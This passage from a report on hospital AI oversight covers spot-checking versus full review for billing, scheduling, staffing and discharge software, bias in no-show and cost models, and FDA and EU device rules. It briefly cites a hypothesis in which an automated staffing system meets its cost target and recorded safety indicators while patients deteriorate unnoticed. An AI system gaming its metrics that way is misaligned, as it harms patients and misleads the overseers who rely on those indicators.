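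Sampling works well here for two reasons that don't apply to most clinical decisions. The software repeats its errors, so checking a few hundred cases can reveal an error that affects thousands, and the hospital can correct the old bills once it finds the error. A sample is much less likely to catch a rare, expensive error, such as a wrong code on one long intensive care stay.

### Where a sample would do

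Automatic approvals suit spot-checking. An insurer can approve requests that meet its published conditions, then check a random sample for each procedure and look more closely at doctors whose requests rise suddenly. A person should check more of the requests for implants and major operations before approval, because recovering the money doesn't undo surgery the patient didn't need.

Spot-checking is not suitable for automatic refusals. A clinician should review every refusal before it goes out, with the full record and enough time to read it. Sampling is still useful as a second check that clinicians are really reviewing the cases. An insurer or regulator could record how long each review takes and how often clinicians overturn the software's advice, then have independent clinicians re-examine a random set of refusals. If reviewers spend a few seconds on each case and almost always agree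 with the software, the refusals are in effect still automatic.

Hospitals could move authorisation requests to spot-checking once software has confirmed that every required document is attached and that each clinical statement matches the record. The insurer will return a poor request, which causes some delay. A request that an agent never sends is more dangerous because the insurer has nothing to return, so the software should give staff a daily list of patients who are booked for treatment without an approval.

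Coding of routine visits and scans is the best candidate for spot-checking, provided the hospital samples each type of visit separately and counts errors that lower the payment as well as those that raise it. The hospital should keep full review for expensive inpatient stays and for diagnoses that raise the payment but appear only once in the record.

How closely an appeal needs to be reviewed depends on whether the patient has been treated. If the care is over and only the payment is in dispute, staff could check a sample of the AI's letters for invented facts. If the patient is still waiting for treatment, a clinician should read each letter before it is sent. A clinician should also review an agent's recommendation not to appeal, since dropping the case may leave the patient without treatment and nobody else is likely to look at it again.

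## Appointments, beds and staffing

Software also helps hospitals decide when patients come in, which beds they get and how many nurses look after them. Among US hospitals that use predictive AI, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, according to survey figures cited in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026). Most people would call these decisions operational, and staff can often correct an error within hours.

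| Decision | What the software does | When an error shows | Who can undo it | Harm if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Estimates who will miss a visit; may double-book the slot | The same session | Scheduler | Long waits, patients who give up |
| Bed assignment | Predicts admissions and matches patients to beds | Within hours | Bed manager or ward nurse | Delayed care, or a ward that can't monitor the patient properly |
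| Discharge planning | Predicts who will leave in the next day or two | Within days | Ward team | Blocked beds, or a patient sent home too early |
| Operating room schedule | Predicts how long each operation will take; may release unused time | The same day | Operating room manager | Late or cancelled operations |
| Nurse staffing | Forecasts patient numbers and recommends how many nurses to call in | During the shift, if at all | Nurse manager, if nurses are available | Missed care, longer stays, possibly deaths |

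These decisions also divide a limited supply of time, beds and nurses among patients. Software can make a defensible choice for each patient and still treat one group much worse than another, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time may never notice.

### Reminder calls and overbooking

A no-show model estimates the chance that a patient will miss an appointment from information such as past missed visits and how far ahead the patient booked. The clinic can then call the patient or book a second patient into the same slot.

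The evidence for calling is fairly good. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites a review in which phone calls to high-risk patients cut missed appointments by a median of 39% across three randomised trials. Targeted text messages cut them by 9% in a trial of 158,669 appointments. The same review found three studies of overbooking, and the certainty of any effect was very low. No study has compared calling high-risk patients with calling everyone, so the reduction may be due more to the calls than to the prediction.

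Phoning patients doesn't always reduce missed appointments. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, tested calls to patients with MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. Of the 274 high-risk patients whom staff called, 21.9% missed the scan, compared with 22.0% of 460 who weren't called. Only 58% of those called answered. They attended more often than those who didn't answer, but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway.

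The Zurich model also became less accurate in live use. One of its best predictors was a blank in the field for the reason for the scan, and staff had begun to leave fewer blanks. To detect the decline, the hospital had to compare hundreds of predictions with what patients did. Checking single predictions would not have revealed it, because even a useful no-show model is wrong about most of the people it flags. In testing, about six of the ten patients this model ranked highest each week turned up.

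An unnecessary reminder call takes a minute of staff time, so a clinic can let software choose whom to call without a person approving each name. Overbooking is riskier because when the software wrongly predicts a no-show, two patients arrive for the same slot and one has to wait through no fault of their own.

### A gap that no single booking shows

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. Standard scheduling methods put the patients with the highest no-show risk into overbooked slots or the slots right after them. This keeps the clinic's combined waiting, idle time and overtime low, but in the clinic's data it made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

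Suppose, for example, that a clinic sees 1,000 patients in a month, 200 of them in overbooked slots. The average wait is 45 minutes for an overbooked slot and 20 minutes for an ordinary one.

| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | 300 | 700 |
| In overbooked slots | 120 (40%) | 80 (11%) |
| In ordinary slots | 180 | 620 |
| Average wait | 30 minutes | 23 minutes |

Black patients wait 31% longer, but a supervisor who reviewed all 1,000 bookings would find no errors. Each overbooked patient had a high risk of missing the visit, and the software followed the clinic's policy.

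Counting overbooked patients by group would reveal the problem quickly. A random sample of 100 patients would include, on average, 12 overbooked patients among 30 Black patients and 8 among 70 others, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The clinic would have to record race and compare the groups, which is a different task from checking individual bookings.

If the clinic instead gave overbooked slots to 20% of each group, and waits in each kind of slot stayed the same, each group would wait 25 minutes on average. In practice, more double-booked patients might turn up, because the software would no longer choose only the patients most likely to miss their appointments. But when Samorani and colleagues changed the software's goal from minimising everyone's waiting time to minimising that of the racial group expected to wait longest, the gap disappeared and the overall cost of the schedule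 stayed about the same. Methods that ignored race didn't achieve both, unsurprisingly, since past no-shows, distance and type of insurance can carry much of the same information as race.

How a hospital responds to a prediction matters as much as the prediction. In a randomised project at a US health system that treats many poor and uninsured patients, staff called patients whom a model had flagged as likely to miss a visit. According to Flagel, missed visits fell from 42% to 36% among Black patients and from 36% to 33% overall, so the calls narrowed the gap. Another health system rejected overbooking on equity grounds and used its model for outreach instead.

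Outreach can still leave out patients whose risk the model underestimates. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* found that a primary care model had limited accuracy and warned that some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on calls, depending on the threshold a clinic set.

### When software predicts the wrong thing

In the overbooking example, the predictions were right and the policy caused the harm. Software can also accurately predict something that is a poor substitute for what the hospital needs to know.

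*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It ranked patients by their expected health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

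A reviewer who compared a patient's predicted cost with the actual bill might have found nothing wrong. Reading the medical record wouldn't have helped much, because the reviewer would also have needed to know how sick the patients ranked just above and below were. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with measures of illness across thousands of people.

Tools for beds and discharges could have the same flaw. A model that learns from past discharge dates learns when patients left, which isn't always when they were well enough to leave. If patients with one kind of insurance used to wait four extra days for a nursing home place, the model may rank similar patients as unlikely to leave soon, and staff may start their paperwork later. The delay would then make the prediction look correct. Before relying on such a model, a hospital should compare the model's rankings with a separate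 measure, such as the date a doctor considered the patient medically ready to leave.

### Beds, discharges and operating rooms

Some of the largest reported gains come from predicting discharges. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues describe a system for seven hospitals. It estimates each inpatient's chance of leaving within 24 or 48 hours, moving to intensive care or dying in hospital, and predicts where the patient will go after discharge. When comparing a patient who had an outcome with one who didn't, the models gave the first patient the higher chance of it 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the outcome.

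More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use these predictions in their daily reviews. They start the discharge paperwork earlier, and Na and colleagues report that the average stay fell by 0.63 days. For a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, that would free about 17 beds. But clinicians still decide when each patient goes home, according to *Algorithm helps Hartford HealthCare drop hospital stays* in Becker's Hospital Review. The result is therefore evidence for letting software prompt the paperwork without anyone approving each prompt, but it provides little evidence about letting software discharge patients.

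If software predicts that an emergency patient will need a bed, the bed manager can start looking before the doctor has decided to admit the patient. A false alarm may hold a bed empty for an hour or two. If the software misses an admission, the patient is no worse off than without it, provided staff still request beds in the usual way. Delays in admission can be dangerous. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* cites mortality of 17.4% among patients who reached intensive care late from the emergency department and 12.9% among those who had no delay, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

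For operating rooms, the best evidence is a randomised trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. In *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy* (2021), Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues used machine learning the day before surgery to predict how long each operation would take. Among 683 patients, the average error fell from 59.3 to 49.5 minutes, and the average wait for the following patient fell from 49.4 to 16.3 minutes. Surgeons didn't wait longer between cases. The trial lasted less than three months and covered only colorectal and gynaecological surgery. It measured delays, not cancelled operations.

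Newer models predict the length of operations more accurately, but that may not help patients. *Development and evaluation of an operative case length prediction model* reports an average error of 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 for the estimate built into the hospital's record system. The model's effect on delays has not yet been tested. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that better predictions don't automatically produce better schedules, because staff, equipment and recovery beds also limit what a hospital can do.

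Some software already reallocates reserved operating room time automatically. Banner Health, a hospital system based in Arizona, reported that a Qventus product released 369 hours a month, or about 46 eight-hour days, by predicting cancellations (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) driven patient assignment* repeats the figure). The figure doesn't show how often a surgeon then needed the time for an urgent patient. A hospital could let software release time without approval if surgeons can reclaim it, and could count how often it has to refuse their requests. It should also check which patients are scheduled last. Putting long, unpredictable operations at the end of the day can make sense in each case, but the patients with the most complicated illnesses would then have most of the cancellations.

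### Nurse staffing

Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, tested software that recommends staffing in two steps. It forecasts demand several weeks ahead, when managers set the basic roster, and again the day before, when they can offer extra pay to "surge" nurses. During a pilot of just over four months in a large US emergency department, staffing costs fell by $162 an hour compared with an earlier period, after adjustment for patient numbers and other factors. The average wait rose by about four minutes, from 0.49 to 0.55 hours. Length of stay and the share of patients who left without being seen didn't change significantly.

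The researchers credit the software with using nurses more efficiently, but much of the saving may have come from unfilled shifts. The department averaged 18.6 nurses on duty during the pilot, down from 21.1. It was also 3.5 nurses short of the recommended number on average, which implies that the software recommended about 22. If those averages cover the same days, following the recommendations would have required more nurses than before. For day shifts, managers reported following the advice 17.4% of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 40.6% of the time.

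The study measured costs and how patients moved through the department, but not missed care, such as a late dose or a patient whom nobody helped to the toilet. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review from November 2026, concludes that the evidence doesn't support crediting AI with reducing missed care.

A study that didn't involve AI gives an idea of the harm understaffing could do. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) analysed 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in Japan. They matched similar patients whose wards had more or fewer nursing hours than usual. The two groups differed by an average of only about 28 minutes of nursing per patient per day. In-hospital mortality was 3.1% in the understaffed group and 2.8% in the other, and the average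 stay was 14.6 days compared with 13.8. Understaffing on evening and night shifts alone wasn't linked to more deaths. The study is observational, so sicker patients may explain part of the difference despite the matching.

If the effect is real, it amounts to about three extra deaths per 1,000 patients. A reviewer who read the records of the 31 patients who died could not tell which three would have lived with more nurses. A single hospital would also struggle to see the increase in its own figures, because 31 deaths instead of 28 is well within normal variation.

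Park and Newbold argue that automated staffing could make such harm more widespread, because a flawed rule can affect every ward that uses it on the same night. For example, they say, a system told to cut evening labour costs while keeping recorded safety indicators within range might meet both goals but harm patients whose decline the indicators register too late. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet observed it in nursing on a large scale.

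A department with two shifts a day makes only about 730 staffing decisions a year, and each affects many patients, so a nurse manager can reasonably approve them all. The manager also needs the authority to schedule more staff than the software recommends, and figures on missed care from before the software was introduced. Without those figures, the hospital can't tell whether its savings came with a loss of care for patients.

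### Clinical decisions that look administrative

A patient moved out of intensive care loses close monitoring and may deteriorate on a ward where each nurse has more patients, even though the move can appear on a bed manager's screen as an ordinary transfer. A doctor can send the patient back only if someone notices in time and an intensive care bed is free.

*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) compared a machine learning model's discharge decisions with those of doctors at the Cleveland Clinic. The model and the doctors agreed on 84.5% of 1,986 patient-days, but mostly about patients who obviously had to stay. On the 396 days when at least one favoured discharge, they agreed only 22% of the time. Many of the disagreements were about timing, and 178 of the 307 patients concerned left later the same day.

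The model might still be useful as a warning. Patients whom doctors discharged against its prediction had about twice the risk of returning to intensive care or dying within 72 hours, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). But the researchers traced 25 of the disagreements to faulty data, including cases where patients were on dialysis or drugs to support their blood pressure at the time of the prediction. Software that ordered transfers by itself might miss a dialysis machine that a doctor at the bedside would see.

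Language models have shown a similar weakness in borderline cases. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 on 398 patients in Istanbul. The model matched the doctors' decisions in 87.2% of cases. But among borderline patients, it would have discharged 10 of the 23 whom doctors kept. Current models may do better, but a hospital would need to test them on borderline patients separately, because the easy cases inflate the average.

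The time of a transfer may matter too. Cumberworth, Chequers and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality and readmission rates of patients discharged in-hours and out-of-hours*, note that studies worldwide have reported more deaths after out-of-hours discharge from intensive care. They suspected that patients leaving for end-of-life care had inflated the difference. *Nighttime intensive care unit discharge and outcomes*, a matched comparison, found mortality of 6.5% after night-time discharge and 5.6% after daytime discharge, a difference that wasn't significant. The evidence doesn't justify banning night transfers, but a doctor should confirm that the patient is ready and isn't leaving only because someone else needs the bed.

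Emergency departments make a similar decision when they choose which patients need a bed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*, Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 49,350 visits to select patients whom staff could assess and treat sitting up. Treating patients this way saves beds, but selecting them involves judging how ill they are, so a triage nurse should be able to overrule the model before the patient sits down to wait.

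A mistaken delay to an urgent referral is harder to spot because the clinic still runs on time and nobody complains. Suppose a doctor refers a patient with rectal bleeding for a colonoscopy, and the software moves the appointment back six weeks because the patient has missed visits before. If the patient has cancer, the error may come to light months later, when the tumour is harder to treat. Blalock, Corona and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, point out that missed endoscopy appointments already delay diagnosis.

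A high no-show risk can even be a reason to see a patient sooner. Flagel cites research in which patients who missed more primary care appointments had up to three times the mortality of others, after adjustment for their illnesses. The missed visits may not have caused those deaths, but a scheduler that gives later appointments to patients likely to miss them would delay care for a group with unusually high mortality.

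For referrals, the doctor could set the latest acceptable appointment date and let the software choose any slot before it. The clinic could spot-check those bookings. If no slot is free in time, or the patient cancels and the next opening is too late, the software should pass the case to a clinician, who can find a slot elsewhere or decide that the patient can safely wait.

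## What medical device classes say about oversight

The FDA sorts medical devices, including some software, into three classes by risk. A hospital can't rely on these classes to decide which systems need full review and which need only spot-checks. Class II alone includes both software whose every output a person must review and software that acts without any review, and much hospital AI has no class because it isn't legally a device.

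### The three classes

The FDA has classified about 1,700 types of device, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. The agency bases each type's class on how much control it considers necessary to assure safety and effectiveness, and the class determines what a company must submit before selling the device. The risk levels below come from the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*.

| Class | Risk | Usual route to market | Main evidence | Example |
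|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | No application for most types | Registration, sound manufacturing, honest labelling | Tongue depressor; few AI devices |
| II | Moderate to high | 510(k) or De Novo | Comparison with a similar device, or tests of a new type | Software that calculates insulin doses |
| III | High | Premarket approval | Usually clinical trials | The machine that files cervical smears unread |

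Most AI devices are in class II. A company whose product resembles one already on the market files a 510(k) application to show that the two are "substantially equivalent". If nothing similar exists and the risk isn't high, the company can ask for a De Novo classification. The FDA then decides what evidence and safeguards the new type needs, and later products can claim equivalence to it.

The FDA can clear a device through its 510(k) process without a clinical study, even if the device is software that tells patients how much insulin to take. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, as equivalent to an older insulin calculator. It classified both as a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a legal category written for lung tests. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and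 the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings and symptoms by voice or chat. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The company bills UpDoc as the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. But the model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

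That is defensible for arithmetic that follows a clinician's plan, but it isn't evidence that patients' blood sugar improved. The conversation could also introduce errors. If the language model recorded a reading of 110 as 210, the algorithm would follow the plan using the wrong number. The FDA's summary doesn't include a rate for such mistakes, so a clinic using the app would do well to compare a sample of recordings with the numbers the app stored.

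### Authorised to work without a reader

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It was the first AI diagnostic system the agency allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation, Muoio reported in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, upload the images and get a result within minutes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year. No specialist has to review the result, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018).

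Unlike UpDoc, IDx-DR was backed by a clinical trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients screened had more than mild retinopathy, the software would refer 87 of them, miss 13, and unnecessarily refer about 95 of the others.

Thirteen missed cases matter, but several features of the task limit the harm. The software checks one kind of image for one condition, and it rejects poor-quality images. A specialist examines everyone it refers, and patients it clears should have another test within a year, usually before slowly developing damage becomes severe. Some of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

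FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* also limits the software to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A hospital that used it to monitor patients already under treatment would be relying on accuracy figures from a different group of patients.

Other class II software acts on the patient directly. Insulet's SmartAdjust reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the flow of an insulin pump. Nobody approves each change, since the patient would have to keep waking at night to do so. The FDA first allowed SmartAdjust for type 1 diabetes and later extended it to adults with type 2.

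### Why a class can't serve as an oversight tier

| System | FDA status | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction warnings | Generally not a device | The prescriber |
| Genius, which selects cells from cervical smears | Class II | A person must review every gallery of cells |
| IDx-DR | Class II | Nobody has to read the images |
| SmartAdjust | Class II | Nobody approves each adjustment |
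| FocalPoint, which ranks cervical smears | Class III | Nobody reads up to 25% of slides |

Genius and IDx-DR reached the market by the same route and are in the same class, but Genius requires full human review and IDx-DR requires none. The FDA classifies a type of device by its intended use and the controls it needs. Human review is one possible control. Others include a clinical trial, a limit on who may use the device, and a lock that stops it in an emergency.

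The class also can't reflect conditions in a particular hospital, because the FDA doesn't reclassify software for each hospital that buys it. One hospital might have patients much like those in the company's tests and an experienced nurse who catches the software's mistakes, while another using the same software has older, sicker patients and an agency nurse on a first shift.

A product's authorisation is more useful than its class because it may state what people have to do. A laboratory that reviewed only a sample of Genius galleries would be outside the authorised use, however good its results were, and a laboratory with FocalPoint can't file half its slides unread. A hospital should therefore treat any review the authorisation requires as a minimum. It can check more, for example by having a specialist examine a random sample of the eyes that IDx-DR cleared.

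Authorised software can also change without a new application. UpDoc's clearance includes a "predetermined change control plan", a list of changes the company may make if they pass agreed tests. The company may change the maximum dose clinicians can set, accept data from new sources and add dosing features, such as corrections before meals. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. If a hospital justified light checking with tests of one version, it would need to know when the company makes such changes.

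### Software that isn't a device

The FDA regulates only a subset of AI in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for hospital administration such as billing, claims, appointment schedules and admissions. The exclusion covers much of the software for payments, beds and clinic bookings, even though a mistake in it can delay urgent care. It probably doesn't cover software that judges whether a patient is well enough to leave intensive care, whatever the vendor calls it.

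The law also excludes clinical decision support that meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

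FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) applies these conditions to dozens of examples. Software that works out a potassium level from an analyser's signal is a device, but software that reads the finished result from the record may not be. Warnings about allergies and drug interactions can qualify for the exemption. A sepsis alarm doesn't, partly because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for it. In another example, a tool that lists follow-up options after a mammogram is a device, even though the decision isn't urgent, because it doesn't show the doctor which information it used or which factors mattered most.

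The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change is that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An AI that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider can now reach hospitals under this policy. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the revisions without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

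As a result, more software will reach hospitals without an FDA check, and the clinician's review will matter more. A single suggestion may also be easier to accept without thinking than a list, which at least shows the doctor there are alternatives. In the same guidance, the FDA warns that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

### When removing the reviewer changes the legal position

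Decision support software can be exempt from medical device rules because a clinician makes the final decision. If a hospital stops reviewing the software's output, the software may lose that exemption and be classified as a device.

An AI that drafts answers to patients' messages about their medicines may be exempt from FDA device rules while a nurse reads each draft and decides what to send, because its advice goes to a professional. If it sends the same words straight to the patient, the FDA treats it as a device. The agency may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk uses, but advice about whether to stop an anticoagulant would be unlikely to qualify. Removing the nurse from automatic replies about parking shouldn't matter, because they aren't medical advice.

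The condition on independent review requires only that clinicians be able to examine the basis for the advice, with no proof that they do. The software therefore keeps its regulatory status even if a doctor approves every suggestion in four seconds. A hospital that admits these approvals are worthless and replaces them with a well-designed random audit may have a legal problem, even if the audit catches more errors. Hospitals and vendors therefore have a reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature even when it doesn't protect anyone.

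Which person the hospital removes from the process also matters. When software releases a drug order without a pharmacist's review, a doctor has already decided to prescribe the drug. No professional has made that decision if an AI agent both chooses the drug and places the order, so the software is much harder to describe as decision support.

Responsibility is less clear when the hospital makes the change. The FDA judges software largely by its intended use, which is usually defined by the company that sells it. If the company sold a drafting tool and the hospital switched on automatic sending, the company could reasonably object that it never offered the product for that use. Before dropping review, a hospital should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the intended use includes acting without review, and to state whether the FDA has authorised that use. If the hospital built the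 tool itself, its lawyers would have to put the question to the FDA. Utah's renewal pilot is a weak precedent because, according to the Associated Press, the FDA has signalled only that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Such software can legally work without a human reviewer, as IDx-DR has since 2018. But its maker had to run a trial first, and many companies would rather avoid that burden. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA rules, told MedTech Dive that companies are reluctant to go first, and that many are staying with products outside the agency's oversight until it clarifies what it will require of generative AI.

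### European rules

The European Union has four medical device classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa and above. There is no general exemption for advice that a clinician can review, so an antibiotic recommendation tool that the FDA does not regulate could need an outside assessment in Europe. Removing the reviewer is therefore less likely to turn software into a device in Europe than in the United States, though the maker may have to change the software's stated purpose and produce new evidence.

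The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need this independent assessment. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and hospitals must assign competent staff to oversee them. The Act doesn't require a person to check every output. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

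### The FDA's position on AI agents

The FDA has no separate rules for AI agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency still had to develop its policy in early November. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

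According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an agent that documents visits, coordinates care or contacts patients may fall outside the device rules, while one that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action may fall under them. WellSpan's agent, which books appointments, probably belongs in the first group. Duke's agent on the nurse triage line is harder to place, because deciding which callers need a nurse can be a clinical judgment. The FDA is asking how to assess both kinds of triage error: failing to pass on urgent cases and passing on too many non-urgent ones.

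The paper also proposes a grid that ranks risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by what the software does. The software's role has four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). In the paper's examples, an AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-busting treatment for a stroke, although both act alone. Telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

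This grid is closer to an oversight tier than the device classes are, because it accounts for how independently the software acts. But "supervision" could mean anything from a doctor approving every order to a doctor checking a few each week. Covington also points out that the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to classes I to III.

The FDA's most relevant question for spot-checking is whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors the product more closely afterward, for instance by having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring finds failures only after patients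 have been exposed to them, and a small sample may take months to reveal a rare one. Lenz adds that the agency has endorsed similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

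## Which decisions belong in which oversight tier

Each hospital has to sort its own decisions into **oversight tiers**, groups of decisions that get the same kind of human check, because device classes don't determine how closely staff should check a system. A decision's tier depends on how much harm an error can do, whether staff can undo it, and how soon it shows. It also depends on how often errors occur, what share reviewers catch, and whether the same error repeats across patients.

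### The cases compared

| Decision | Worst likely harm | Can staff undo an error? | When it shows | Measured error rate | Catch rate | What would repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a serious drug warning | Death | Not once the patient has taken the drug | Hours to days | 3% of overrides in Leuven, 18% in Boston | Unknown | A doctor's habit |
| Releasing a common drug order | Death for a few drugs, little for most | A long course, yes; a single dose, no | Hours to days | 1.4% of orders that passed Mayo's rules | Unknown | A wrong rule |
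| Renewing a prescription | Bleeding or stroke | Partly | Weeks to months | 3% in Utah, after two physicians' reviews | Unknown | A question the AI never asks |
| Releasing a blood count | Missed leukaemia | Usually, by repeating the test | Days to weeks | About 10% of counts that a Thai hospital's rules would release | Unknown | A drifting analyser |
| Filing a cervical smear as normal | Missed cancer | Often, at the next smear | Years | At least 0.2% | 27% for second readers | A cell type the machine ranks too low |
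| Signing an AI-drafted note | Wrong treatment later | Yes, until someone acts on it | Days to years | 5% with a potentially serious error | Unknown | A flaw in the scribe |
| Sending an AI-drafted reply about symptoms | Death | Only if the patient gets help in time | Hours to days | 7% of an older model's drafts | About a third | A symptom the AI misreads |
| Refusing to cover a treatment | Weeks without needed care | The refusal, but not the delay | Days to weeks | Unknown | Unknown | A misread condition of coverage |
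| Coding a visit | Wrong payment | Yes | Months, or never | 17% for human coders in older British studies | Unknown | A misapplied billing rule |
| Booking an appointment | Late diagnosis | Usually | The same day, or months later | Unknown | Unknown | The scheduling policy |
| Staffing a shift | Deaths | Not after the shift | Seldom visible | Unknown | Unknown | A bad forecast used on every ward |

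A hospital can't rank these decisions by error rate, because the studies counted different things. Mayo's 1.4% error rate includes orders that a pharmacist rescheduled to before breakfast. The 7% rate for draft replies about symptoms includes only drafts that could have caused severe harm or death.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Researchers have measured it for only two of these decisions, and in both cases the reviewers missed most of the errors. One of those results comes from a simulation with 20 physicians. For the other decisions, a hospital that ended full review wouldn't know how much protection it had given up.

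The choice of tier also has to account for how quickly an error can cause harm, as well as how severe the harm would be. A missed cervical precancer can kill, but it usually grows slowly enough for the next smear to find it, while a missed blood clot can kill the same day.

### A rough estimate of harm

A simple formula combines several of these properties:

harms = N × e × h × (1 − s × c)

Suppose a hospital makes N = 10,000 decisions, of which a share e = 1% contain an error. A share h = 5% of those errors would harm a patient if nobody corrected them. Reviewers check a share s of the decisions before release, and they catch a share c = 60% of the errors in the decisions they review.

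| Share reviewed before release | Errors caught | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 2 |
| A random 10% | 6 | 4.7 |
| None | 0 | 5 |

The random 10% check prevents little more harm than no check. It finds errors at the same rate per review as full review does, so it prevents a tenth as much harm.

If the hospital instead chooses which decisions to review by risk, s becomes the share of harmful errors that fall among those decisions. With the values from the invented example at the start, checking only the riskiest fifth of orders leaves about 2 harms, the same as full review.

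The share of errors that cause harm can matter more than the share that reviewers catch. Suppose 1% of replies contain an error, whether they are about symptoms or parking. If 20% of the errors about symptoms would harm someone and reviewers catch only a third of them, full review would prevent nearly 7 harms per 10,000 replies. If only one in 1,000 errors about parking would harm someone and reviewers catch 60% of them, full review would prevent 0.06 harms per 10,000 replies.

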